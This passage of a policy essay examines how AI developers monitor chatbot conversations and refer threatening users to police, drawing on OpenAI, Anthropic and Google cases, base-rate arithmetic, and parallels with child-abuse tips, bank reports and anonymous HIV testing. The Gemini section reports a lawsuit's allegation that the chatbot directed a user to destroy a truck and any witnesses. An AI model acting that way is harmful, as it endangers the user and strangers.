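The Tumbler Ridge case also shows a weakness in treating a ban as the cautious middle option. A ban stops OpenAI's tools from helping the user, at least for a time, and that may be most of what is needed with a spammer or a fraudster. But someone who may be planning violence also learns from the ban that the company has noticed. If that person returns undetected, the new account has no history attached, so a reviewer who reads one ambiguous message there will not know that colleagues once argued about calling the police.

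If the company instead leaves the account open and watches it, it knowingly keeps serving a person it considers dangerous. Referring the user to the police avoids that problem, but it brings the police into the life of someone who may only have been writing fiction. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account without making a referral, so nobody outside the company except the user learned of its concern.

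In the letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of repeat violators, prioritising the highest-risk offenders, periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence, and set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. The letter set no deadline or measure for any of these commitments. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police to the banned account. Lawsuits over the lack of a police referral followed, including the new ones covered in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

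### Two cases in which Anthropic called the police

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. It told officers that he intended to kill the company's employees, according to a police report obtained by a local news site, the San Francisco Standard, and summarised by Brinsa. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. As of 4 September, he had not been arrested or charged.

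An Anthropic spokesperson described the case as the company's safeguards "working as intended". Software or staff did notice the message, somebody judged it serious and the police heard about it. But more than three and a half days passed between the message and the report, and Anthropic hasn't explained how long the message waited for a reader and how long the decision took. If the man had meant what he wrote and acted over the weekend, the police would have heard too late. In the warehouse example, where the user threatens on a Thursday that his managers will not see the weekend, the same delay would mean the police didn't hear until Monday.

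Taken literally, the message would have met almost any threshold, because it named a weapon and a victim. Reviewers only had to judge whether the man was serious, with little to go on except the text. The threat was also against Anthropic's own chief executive and staff, which gave the company a stronger motive to report it than it would have had for a threat against a stranger. That doesn't make the decision wrong, and most employers would call the police about such a message, but the case is a poor guide to how Anthropic treats threats against strangers.

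The next known case involved such a target. Early on Saturday 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The following night, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Constantin (2026), in *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*, uses the arrest report to describe how Anthropic handled the messages. Automated monitoring for key phrases and threatening content flagged them, and they were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement.

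Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The sheriff said she later told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. The charge is for making a threat and doesn't establish that she would have carried one out.

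The reported messages were sent to Claude, and the sheriff's office learned of them from Anthropic. Here too the outcome depended on a reviewer's judgement of whether a person who writes such things to a chatbot at five in the morning is announcing a plan or venting to something that feels private. The second message probably made the decision easier because it added a weapon to the threat. Anthropic's report gave the sheriff a chance to check before anybody was hurt, though no public evidence shows whether an attack would otherwise have happened.

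Both of Anthropic's cases were easier to recognise than the one OpenAI faced in June 2025. The Claude users stated what they intended and whom they would attack, while the Tumbler Ridge attacker, as far as public accounts show, had described scenarios. Explicit threats are easy for software to flag and for reviewers to match against a standard, but some people who make them are joking or venting. Someone who has decided to kill may have no reason to tell a chatbot, and may ask only about guns and school hours. Loosening the criteria was a reasonable response. It also makes reviewers' judgement more important, because they now have to infer a danger the user hasn't stated.

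### The claim that Google ignored 38 flags

In a wrongful death lawsuit against Google, a Florida father alleges that the company's systems flagged his son's Gemini account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, according to the Miami Herald. He also claims that Google never restricted the account.

The son began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing help and travel planning, according to the suit's timeline in Fortune (2026). He used it more and more, and allegedly came to believe it was influencing events in the real world. On 29 September he drove towards Miami airport with knives and tactical gear. According to the suit, Gemini had sent him to intercept a truck and destroy it along with any witnesses (Time, 2026). He killed himself three days later.

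Google responded that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It added that it was reviewing the claims and that its models "are not perfect". In its reply, Google didn't explain what happened to the flags. The family's lawyer says it isn't clear whether the most alarming chats ever reached Google's human reviewers, according to another article in Fortune (2026).

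If the allegation is accurate, Google's system detected the problem but nobody acted on it. The 38 flags alone don't show whether a person reviewed the chats. A flag for "sensitive content" might put a conversation in a queue for a reviewer, or it might only prompt the software to show a hotline number. If the flags only triggered a hotline number, the remedy would be a rule that sends an account to a reviewer after repeated flags, however minor each flag looks by itself. If reviewers did see the chats and left the account alone, Google would need to change its instructions to them instead.

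The case also fits badly into a system that separates self-harm from violence against others. According to the suit, this user was a danger to himself and to strangers in the same week. A hotline number is a sensible response to a user in despair, but it does not protect a truck driver whom the user has set out to attack.

### How often developers go to the police

OpenAI disclosed its first figure for referrals over possible violence on 30 October 2026. Together with the other totals that OpenAI publishes, it gives a rough picture of how information about users leaves the company:

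| What OpenAI counted | Period in 2026 | Number | Who took the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | July to September | Over 200 | OpenAI |
| Government requests for data other than content | January to June | 620 | A government |
| Government requests for content | January to June | 146 | A government |
| Emergency requests from governments | January to June | 28 | A government |
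| Reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC | January to June | 126,597 | OpenAI, as US law requires |

The periods differ, so the rows aren't exactly comparable, but OpenAI made at least seven times as many referrals in three months as it received emergency requests in the six months before. In urgent cases, the police seem to learn about a user from OpenAI far more often than they ask OpenAI about one. According to O'Leary's letter, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI refers roughly one user in a million each quarter, or fewer.

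Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't break the total down by country or agency, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so it's impossible to tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals.

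OpenAI said that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and cited two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about the arrest of a farmer in Brazil. The farmer was arrested over two months of chats in which he allegedly planned to murder his young son and attack the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

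The Brazilian case is weak support for OpenAI's claim. A child may well be safer because of the referral, but a disputed accusation doesn't establish that there was a plot. The referral also cannot be one of the 200, because OpenAI must have made it by 20 June, 54 days before 13 August, and the third quarter had not yet begun.

The case also shows how much control a developer has over what the police see. The man's lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could help either side, since they might show that the chatbot steered the conversation towards violence, discouraged it, or was helping him write a story. Without them, an investigator has to guess at the context that OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to consider. More time and detail can be lost when information goes through the FBI, which is presumably why Canadian ministers asked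 for direct contacts.

### What the figures cannot show

We can't tell from these numbers how many referrals were warranted. Arrests would be a poor measure even if OpenAI counted them, since police can arrest someone who was never going to hurt anybody and fail to arrest someone who was. If officers visit a user and no attack follows, it's just as hard to know whether the visit prevented one or the user would never have attacked anyway. Following up every referral after six months or a year would help, particularly if the police recorded whether they had found a weapon, a written plan or an identifiable target.

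Missed cases are even harder to count. The Tumbler Ridge case became known because it ended in a massacre and OpenAI still had a record of the ban. If a reviewer dismisses a flag and the user later assaults a former partner, nobody may ever connect the two events. A developer could look for such cases by searching its old flags for people charged with serious violence, but it would have to keep the flags, and a way to identify the users, for years.

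Figures on the earlier steps would be easier to produce because the companies already have them. These figures include the time from a flag to the first human review, the share of reviewed cases that reviewers dismiss, the number they take seriously but judge to be below the referral threshold, and the number of banned users the company catches returning. An outsider could use them to tell whether a developer was struggling to detect misuse, judge cases, set the referral threshold or keep banned users out, without reading any conversations.

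OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports are to include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't listed the measures they will contain or committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

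## What does individual action cost people who pose no danger?

Even a careful developer would probably report more harmless people to the police than dangerous ones. The share of users who pose a danger of mass violence (the base rate) is tiny, so even a small error rate among all other users produces far more false reports than there are attackers.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A chatbot has a billion users, and over a year 100 of them plan an attack. Its classifier flags 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users, or about 100,000 people. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people flagged planned an attack.

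Reviewers then read the flagged conversations and decide whom to report to the police. Suppose they are good at it, and report 90% of the flagged attackers and only 1% of the flagged harmless people. They report 81 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people, so roughly 7% of the reports are right. The other 19 attackers go unreported, 10 because the classifier missed them and 9 because a reviewer dismissed them. For each attacker the company reports, its staff read the conversations of more than 1,200 harmless people and give the police the names of about 12 of them.

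Multiplying odds gives the same answer and makes the difficulty easier to see. The odds that a random user is an attacker are 1 to 10 million. An attacker is 9,000 times as likely as anyone else to get a flag (90% against 0.01%), and reviewers are 90 times as likely to uphold a flag on an attacker as on an innocent user (90% against 1%). Together the two steps multiply the odds by 810,000. That is very strong evidence by most standards, but attackers are so rare that it raises the odds to only about 1 to 12.

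Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Classifier catches all 100 attackers | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 attackers among the users | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
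| 10 attackers among the users | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold makes referrals much more accurate, while catching every attacker barely helps. A developer can't choose how many attackers it has, so it has most to gain from reducing false alarms. The real gains would probably be smaller than those in the table. A stricter classifier first stops flagging the easy mistakes, such as video game plots, which leaves reviewers with the harmless messages that look most like real threats, and they would probably refer more than 1% of those. A stricter classifier would also usually miss more attackers.

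The example also assumes one decision per user. If the classifier had a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each conversation, and every user had 100 conversations a year, it would wrongly flag about 1% of users, or ten million people, at least once in that year.

The example is too harsh in one respect, because it counts everyone except the 100 attackers as a mistake. Some of the thousand may be stalking somebody or thinking of suicide, and a visit might help them or the people around them. The total is realistic, since OpenAI would make a little over 800 referrals a year at its third-quarter rate. But nobody outside the company can tell whether 7% or 70% of those referrals are right.

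### Millions of tips about child abuse

We can check this arithmetic against older reporting systems. The CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998, takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US companies must report abuse material there once they become aware of it, and a 2024 law extended the duty to child sex trafficking and to adults who approach children online for sex. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and identified about 53,000 of them, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

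OpenAI's reports rose from roughly 75,000 in the first half of 2025 (Pfefferkorn, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*) to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them proved correct. They should be easier to get right than reports about threats, because possessing an image of child sexual abuse is itself a crime and software can compare files with known examples.

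Even this kind of matching can produce mostly false reports at scale. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web before using them to train AI models, and reported 1,098,047 suspected matches to NCMEC. Its staff checked them afterwards and found that only 4,376 showed abuse. Amazon withdrew the other 99.6%, which were false. The software had wrongly flagged fewer than one file in a thousand, but real abuse images were so rare in the collection that most of the matches were false.

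Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had deliberately set a loose standard for a match so that it wouldn't miss anything. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn in January 2026 that it had learned of the false matches only the week before. By then, the reports had been treated for months as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, both by journalists and in a US Senate press release. No user came under suspicion, because the files came from the web, not from anyone's account. If the same scanner had run on customers' uploads, it would have led to accusations against people. Amazon Photos, which does scan uploads, has people verify each match before reporting it, and it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in the same year.

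The police then have to decide which reports to open. For Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, researchers interviewed 66 people from technology companies, police forces and civil society. They found officers overwhelmed by the number of reports, but thought the deeper problem was that reports look alike. An officer may receive two that each describe one person uploading one image. Nothing in them shows which to investigate first, even though only one would lead to a child whom the uploader is abusing.

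Poor reports make this worse. According to NCMEC, more than a tenth of companies' 2025 reports had too little information to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC names 12 companies for which this was true of more than half their reports, including two chatbot developers, xAI and Character Technologies, though it says xAI's reports improved in early 2026. OpenAI isn't on the list. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists another 133,000 reports that were marked as involving generative AI but had too little detail to show what part AI played.

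In 2024 the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, received 205,728 tips from NCMEC and judged 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law, according to its *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that about 16,000 cases went on to the state authorities. Errors don't explain all of the drop from tips to cases, since US and German law differ and one case can combine several tips. But BKA staff still had to look at the tips that went no further, and each may have contained somebody's private pictures or messages.

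Still, the useful tips can matter a great deal. The Indiana radio station WWBL reports that the state's task force received 29,635 tips in 2025, opened 3,164 investigations, made 499 arrests and rescued 126 children from ongoing abuse. Not all of those arrests began with a tip, so dividing arrests by tips would not give a success rate. Many of the people the Stanford researchers interviewed called the CyberTipline enormously valuable. A system that sends police many useless reports can still be worth having if the useful ones stop something terrible and the useless ones do little damage. But a company that wrongly reports someone can do that person considerable damage.

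### Two fathers and their doctors

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes what happened to Mark, a San Francisco father who asked the paper to withhold his surname. In February 2021 his young son's penis was swollen and painful. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers.

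Google closed his account two days after he took the photographs. He lost more than a decade of e-mails, contacts and photographs. Google also supplied his phone service, so he lost his phone number and couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. Google reported him through the CyberTipline, and police obtained warrants for everything in his Google account, including his searches, messages and location history.

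The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and e-mail address no longer worked, so Mark found out about the investigation from a letter in December. Mark appealed to Google with the police report as evidence, but it still refused to restore his account. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures and had later found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

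Google's software is designed to recognise abuse images that nobody has seen before, and a human moderator checks what it flags before the company makes a report. In this case, the moderator could see an explicit picture of a child but not the nurse's request. A father in Houston had almost the same experience that weekend. A detective cleared him as soon as he produced his messages to the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either.

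The newspaper found only these two cases, in a period when Google was closing more than 270,000 accounts a year over such material. Two cases can't establish an error rate, and there may be many more, because people in this position have good reason to keep quiet. Official statistics don't help, because mistakes can appear in them as successes. NCMEC included both boys in the more than 4,260 potential new child victims it reported to the authorities that year.

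Reviewers of chatbot conversations can also mistake a harmless user for a dangerous one, for instance when a threat is a line from a screenplay the user is writing in another program. Banning the user before the police have finished investigating can also remove the easiest way to ask the user about the threat.

### How often investigators use banks' reports

US banks have worked with a similar system for decades. They must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction may indicate money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. As at OpenAI, software raises alerts, staff review them, and the bank reports the ones they don't rule out. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute surveyed 19 large banks about their activity in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, roughly one for every 25 alerts. At the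 banks that tracked follow-up, investigators asked questions about a median of 4% of the reports.

The institute lobbies for banks, which would like to file fewer reports. Its 4% figure also leaves out reports that investigators read without needing to contact the bank. But the volume has kept growing. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, received 4.7 million of them in fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

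Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, publish some of the best evidence that the reports are useful. According to IRS figures, 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a filing under the bank secrecy law, and 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report, so these reports started about one investigation in ten. Yet in about 80% of the investigations, a bank had filed a suspicious activity report on the main subject. Investigators seem to use the reports less to find new suspects than to look up people they already suspect for some other reason.

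In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) argues from this pattern that the government should get a warrant for bank records when it has a suspect, instead of collecting reports on everyone in advance. The argument is weaker for drug or fraud networks, where searching the archive can turn up accounts that investigators didn't know to ask about. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that law enforcement agencies mostly don't track whether the reports help them, which makes the argument hard to settle.

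Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, however innocent they look. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that banks and other businesses filed about 167 million of these reports in ten years, and that agencies accessed fewer than 3% of them in 2023. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a money launderer, but very little if it reports an honest restaurant owner. If lawmakers gave AI developers the same incentives, the police could accumulate records on people who had said something alarming to a chatbot, most of whom nobody would ever investigate or clear.

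An archive would also be much less useful for dealing with a threat of violence than for a tax investigation. A report about a money launderer can still help two years later, but a report that the man in the warehouse example has bought what he needs is useful for perhaps two days.

### Attackers often disclose their plans, but so do other people

The case for watching chatbots closely rests partly on the finding that attackers often tell somebody beforehand. Researchers in threat assessment, the work of judging whether a particular person is likely to become violent, call this leakage. In a 2018 FBI study of 63 people who had carried out active shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun found that 56% had revealed their intent to someone else.

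A developer needs to know how many of the people who talk about an attack go on to commit one. A study that starts with attackers cannot show this, because it leaves out everyone who made the same threat and then did nothing. Suppose that 56 of the 100 attackers in the worked example write an explicit threat, and that 1 in 10,000 of the other users also writes one, out of anger or as a joke. Then about 100,000 people have written threats, and 56 of them are attackers.

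Dewey Cornell and colleagues studied more than 1,800 cases in which Virginia schools had assessed a student's threat, and found that students carried out very few of the threats. Staff had intervened in many cases, so the threats weren't necessarily empty, but most teachers would expect angry teenagers to make threats they don't carry out.

Looking only for explicit threats also misses some dangerous people. In research for the US Secret Service published in 1999, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to doing so. Fewer than a tenth had threatened the target directly or warned the police, although many more had talked about an attack with friends or family, or written about one in a diary. Fein and Vossekuil advised investigators to ask whether a person poses a threat, even if that person hasn't made one. That means looking for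 steps towards an attack, such as getting a weapon or studying the target's movements.

Professional assessors can interview the person, talk to relatives and find out whether there is a gun in the house. A reviewer at an AI company usually has only the chats. A question about shift changes may come from a job applicant, and the company can't call the warehouse to check. These studies also mostly describe attackers from before chatbots existed, so they don't show what share of today's attackers would confide in a chatbot. The 90% detection rate in the worked example may therefore be far too high.

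### What people stop looking up or writing

The harms described so far fall on people whom a developer flags. Monitoring may also affect people the developer never flags, if they avoid writing things because someone might be reading. This chilling effect is difficult to measure because there is no record of what people chose not to write.

The best-known studies use a natural experiment. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches before and after the news in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. They had people rate search terms by how much trouble each might get someone into with the government and how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out. Searches for terms rated high on both fell the most. Part of the decline was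 in health searches, which had nothing to do with terrorism.

Jonathon Penney studied visits to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Visits had been rising before June 2013, but they dropped sharply that month and kept declining afterwards. Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, and most of the readers who stayed away were presumably students, journalists and curious people.

Neither study followed individuals, so other explanations are possible. For instance, interest in terrorism might have faded anyway after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Penney compared the terrorism articles with less sensitive ones to account for this, but no comparison group is perfect. The two studies are reasonable evidence that news of surveillance changes what some people look up, but weaker evidence about how many people it affects or for how long.

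Chatbots could produce a larger effect, because people tell them more than they would type into a search box. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week. Nobody knows what share of them would say nothing for fear of a police visit, but if one in a hundred did, about 10,000 people a week would lose a chance to be pointed towards help.

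Many users may not yet know enough about monitoring to be put off by it. For a study presented in 2025, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that health privacy laws such as HIPAA, which binds doctors and insurers, protected what they typed. News of arrests like the one in Florida could quickly correct such beliefs, but the interviews took place before those arrests and can't show whether it has.

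Evidence is missing on how users' behaviour changes after they learn that a developer reports people. OpenAI and Anthropic could use aggregate monitoring to see whether conversations about suicide, abuse or violent thoughts became rarer after a widely reported arrest. An outside group could tell some volunteers about referral policies and not others, then compare what the two groups were willing to discuss. Surveys about whether monitoring worries people are much weaker evidence, since people often say they care about privacy and then carry on as before. Public health officials had a similar argument over whether reporting HIV cases by name would keep people from getting tested.

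A chilling effect can also make detection worse. Someone planning an attack has the most reason to follow news about referrals, and can switch to a model that runs on a home computer. If dangerous users leave and harmless ones stay, the base rate of dangerous users falls and a larger share of referrals will be wrong. However, attackers who leave lose a more capable assistant, which is a benefit of monitoring even when the police never hear about them.

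### When the police arrive

The known referrals have led to anything from no arrest to weeks in custody. For people in a mental health crisis, a police visit can be dangerous. In the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, which began in 2015, about one in five people killed showed signs of mental illness. Many were armed, and the figure doesn't give the risk of any one visit, which is certainly low. But officers acting on a referral have been told that somebody has threatened to kill and may own a gun, so they arrive expecting violence.

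Hoaxes are a further danger. In 2017 police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed an unarmed man at his front door after a stranger falsely reported a killing and hostages at his address. Someone who got into another person's chatbot account could type a threat there to get the developer to call the police.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. For people who threaten only themselves, a crisis line or a contact they have chosen is usually gentler than the police. The choice is harder when users threaten both themselves and others. A mental health team could accompany the officers, or replace them when there is no sign of a weapon, but many places have no such team at night.

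Missed cases also have victims. None of the people killed or injured at Tumbler Ridge had any say in OpenAI's decision not to call the police. In the worked example, a company that never made referrals would spare 1,000 harmless people a visit, but it would also leave 81 attackers unreported. Many people would accept twelve mistaken visits to stop one massacre if each visit meant two calm officers asking a few questions. Far fewer would accept twelve armed raids, or twelve people permanently losing their accounts. Not every correct referral would prevent an attack, so there would be more than twelve mistaken visits for each attack stopped.

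The tolerable number of mistakes also depends on the harm being prevented, because stopping a fraud doesn't justify as much risk to innocent people as stopping a school shooting. Whatever threshold a developer chooses, it could reduce the harm from its mistakes by asking the police what they found, restoring the account of anyone they clear, and deleting the file. The investigator in San Francisco knew that Mark was innocent, but when Mark asked him to tell Google, he said there was nothing he could do.

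## What happened when health officials could count infections but tell nobody?

In the late 1980s, health officials in the United States and Britain designed HIV surveys that could not identify anyone. In unlinked anonymous testing, a laboratory takes blood left over from another test and removes everything that could identify the patient before testing it for HIV. Officials learn how common the virus is in a group, but nobody can trace a positive result to the patient and tell them. Such testing is stricter than most aggregate monitoring of chatbots, because the chatbot's developer usually still has the users' accounts.

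### Why officials didn't ask for consent

Hospitals already pricked newborns' heels to test for inherited disorders, and the leftover blood could also be tested for HIV. Massachusetts began doing this in 1986 and New York in 1987. A national survey followed in 1988, as Gwinn, Pappaioanou and colleagues describe in *Prevalence of HIV Infection in Childbearing Women in the United States*. The test detects antibodies, which pass from mother to baby, so a positive result meant that the mother had HIV, though most babies who tested positive were not infected themselves.

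The ethical case rested partly on the fact that results couldn't be linked to anyone, so no woman could lose her job, home or partner because of one. International guidelines later followed the same reasoning. *Evaluation of Senegal’s prevention of mother to child transmission of HIV* cites a 2003 rule from UNAIDS and the World Health Organization that testing leftover blood requires no consent if identifiers have been removed.

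Asking for consent would also have made the count unreliable. *Passing the Test*, Abramson's (1999) history of New York's policy, explains that planners expected some mothers to refuse, which would have left a sample that didn't represent all women giving birth. They had good reason to worry, because when New York's women's clinics offered ordinary voluntary tests in 1991 and 1992, between 14% and 66% of women accepted, depending on the clinic.

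Based on earlier hospital studies, planners had expected about 2.5% of mothers in the worst-affected neighbourhoods to have HIV, but the first results showed 4% in Harlem, the South Bronx and part of Brooklyn. Officials could direct help to a neighbourhood without knowing which women there needed it. Within four weeks of starting the survey, the state required family planning and prenatal clinics that served over 300,000 women a year to offer HIV counselling and tests.

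Officials also had little to offer an individual woman. *Routine feedback of test results to participants in clinic- and survey-based surveillance* reports that, without treatment, people saw little personal benefit in learning a result that could bring rejection and anxiety. Rodney Hoff, who designed the Massachusetts survey, said in 1988 that officials would quickly switch to finding individual cases once infected infants could be treated effectively.

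In 1990 a meeting of New York officials, health workers and women affected by HIV set four conditions for attaching names to newborns' HIV test results. Treatment had to benefit infected babies substantially, and the whole family had to have access to care regardless of income. Doctors had to have either a test for the baby's own infection or a treatment safe enough to give uninfected babies. Voluntary testing also had to have failed.

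### The zidovudine trial

In February 1994, researchers stopped a trial early because zidovudine, also called AZT, worked so well at reducing transmission of HIV from mothers to their babies. *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine* (Connor, Sperling and colleagues, 1994) describes the trial, which enrolled 477 pregnant women with HIV and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Neither the women nor their doctors knew which they were getting. Women in the zidovudine group took capsules five times a day during pregnancy and received the drug through a drip during labour, and their babies had it for six weeks after birth.

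The researchers knew the HIV status of 363 babies at that point. Thirteen of the 180 in the zidovudine group had the virus, compared with 40 of the 183 in the placebo group. Allowing for babies they had not yet followed for long enough, they estimated infection rates at 18 months of 8.3% and 25.5%, a reduction of about two thirds. At those rates, treating six women would prevent roughly one infection.

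Before the trial, women who weren't told that the survey had found HIV in their samples were spared some distressing news. After the trial, a woman who didn't know she was infected could miss the chance to protect her next child. The national survey also showed the scale of the problem. According to CDC's *U.S. Public Health Service Recommendations for Human Immunodeficiency Virus Counseling*, about 7,000 women with HIV gave birth in the United States each year from 1989 to 1992, and 1,000 to 2,000 of their babies became infected.

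But attaching names to the survey's results would have come too late for most of this treatment, because the women in the trial started zidovudine during pregnancy and the survey tested blood taken after birth. The trial was therefore a strong argument for testing pregnant women, but a much weaker one for identifying the newborns in the survey.

### The fight over New York's babies

The political campaign against anonymous testing had started before the trial ended. Nettie Mayersohn, a state legislator from Queens, learned of the survey in 1993 and introduced a bill to tell parents the results. She accused the state of "using babies for statistical purposes" while denying them treatment. Abramson points out that the state had no record of which babies had tested positive and wasn't stopping any mother from having a test. That reply was accurate but incomplete, because the state had chosen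 not to identify the babies. Its laboratory tested the same drops of blood for seven inherited disorders and reported those results.

Mayersohn's side also had medical arguments that didn't depend on zidovudine. Doctors could give exposed babies drugs to prevent a pneumonia that often killed infants with HIV, and warn mothers not to breastfeed. Voluntary testing reached too few women in most places. Harlem Hospital persuaded over 90% of new mothers to take a test, but a paediatrician who had helped set up its clinic for high-risk pregnancies objected that this still missed 10%.

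Opponents replied that testing a newborn meant testing the mother without her consent. They feared that women would avoid prenatal care, where zidovudine could do the most good. CDC acknowledged this fear in its 1995 recommendations and listed other possible harms of a diagnosis. In the studies it cited, 4% to 13% of women reported consequences such as abandonment, domestic violence or severe psychological reactions. CDC recommended counselling every pregnant woman about HIV and offering her a voluntary test.

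The trial moved many doctors away from Mayersohn's position. The state medical society and the New York chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics dropped their support for mandatory newborn testing and instead backed counselling and voluntary tests in pregnancy. But in March 1995 two congressmen proposed requiring states to disclose newborns' HIV status, and in May the CDC suspended the national survey, which it never resumed.

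The Los Angeles Times editorial *How Politics Undermines Good Science* defended the anonymous survey, which had tested more than 12.5 million samples from 45 states. It argued that results arrived too long after birth for immediate treatment, and that about three quarters of the babies who tested positive later proved uninfected. A California state senator had compared the survey to the notorious Alabama study in which researchers left black men's syphilis untreated. The comparison was unfair, since the Alabama researchers knew whom they were leaving untreated, but it was hard to rebut briefly.

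New York kept its survey going without federal money. In May 1996 it began asking new mothers whether they wanted the test result, and in June the legislature passed Mayersohn's bill. Since February 1997 the state has tested every newborn and reported the results by name. Abramson attributes the change mainly to politics, including Democratic leaders' fear of losing seats, and doubts that new science was the deciding factor.

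### What named results achieved

In the first 11 months, New York tested 236,663 newborns and found HIV antibodies in 957. Of their 923 mothers, 96 hadn't known before the birth that they had HIV. When hospitals couldn't reach a mother or persuade her to return, they passed the case to the state, whose staff found and told 68 of these 77 women. Staff couldn't have used the anonymous survey to find any of them. Abramson estimates that 10 to 24 infected babies had mothers who learned of their own infection through the programme.

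Mother-to-child transmission of HIV in New York then fell from 11% in 1997 to under 1% by 2012, according to *Statewide Universal Newborn Screening for Human Immunodeficiency Virus* (Tavakoli, Pearce and colleagues, 2026). Newborn screening probably explains little of that fall, because about 97% of the exposed babies in the paper's 2011 to 2024 screening results had mothers already known to have HIV. The newborn result also takes several days, while babies should preferably start treatment within 6 to 12 hours of delivery.

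Identifying a mother with HIV also did not guarantee that her baby would avoid infection. In *An Evaluation of Perinatal Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmissions in New York State*, Swain, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined 5,722 deliveries by women with HIV between 2007 and 2020. The virus passed to 44 babies, and 29 of their mothers had been diagnosed before the pregnancy. Fourteen had taken no HIV drugs while pregnant. By then the state knew who most of these women were, but it was harder to get them into treatment and keep them there.

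### Why Britain carried on

Britain started its programme in 1990 and continued it long after the zidovudine trial. In *The ethics of unlinked anonymous testing of blood* (2012), Kessel, Datta and colleagues interviewed 23 specialists in four countries about the different choices their governments had made. The British specialists defended the programme mainly by arguing that clinics also offered an ordinary named test, so patients who wanted to know whether they were infected could find out. The anonymous survey counted the infections that named testing missed. The specialists credited those counts with persuading the health service to test pregnant women unless they declined, instead of waiting for them to ask.

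The American interviewees described a country with less trust in government and no general right to health care, where officials tested people they might never treat. The Dutch allowed anonymous surveys only with consent, partly because they feared that testing people without asking would keep high-risk people away from clinics. Norway never ran such surveys, since most people in the relevant groups already accepted ordinary tests. The study had 12 British interviewees and only three or four from each other country, so it is better evidence of the reasons people gave than of how widely those reasons were shared.

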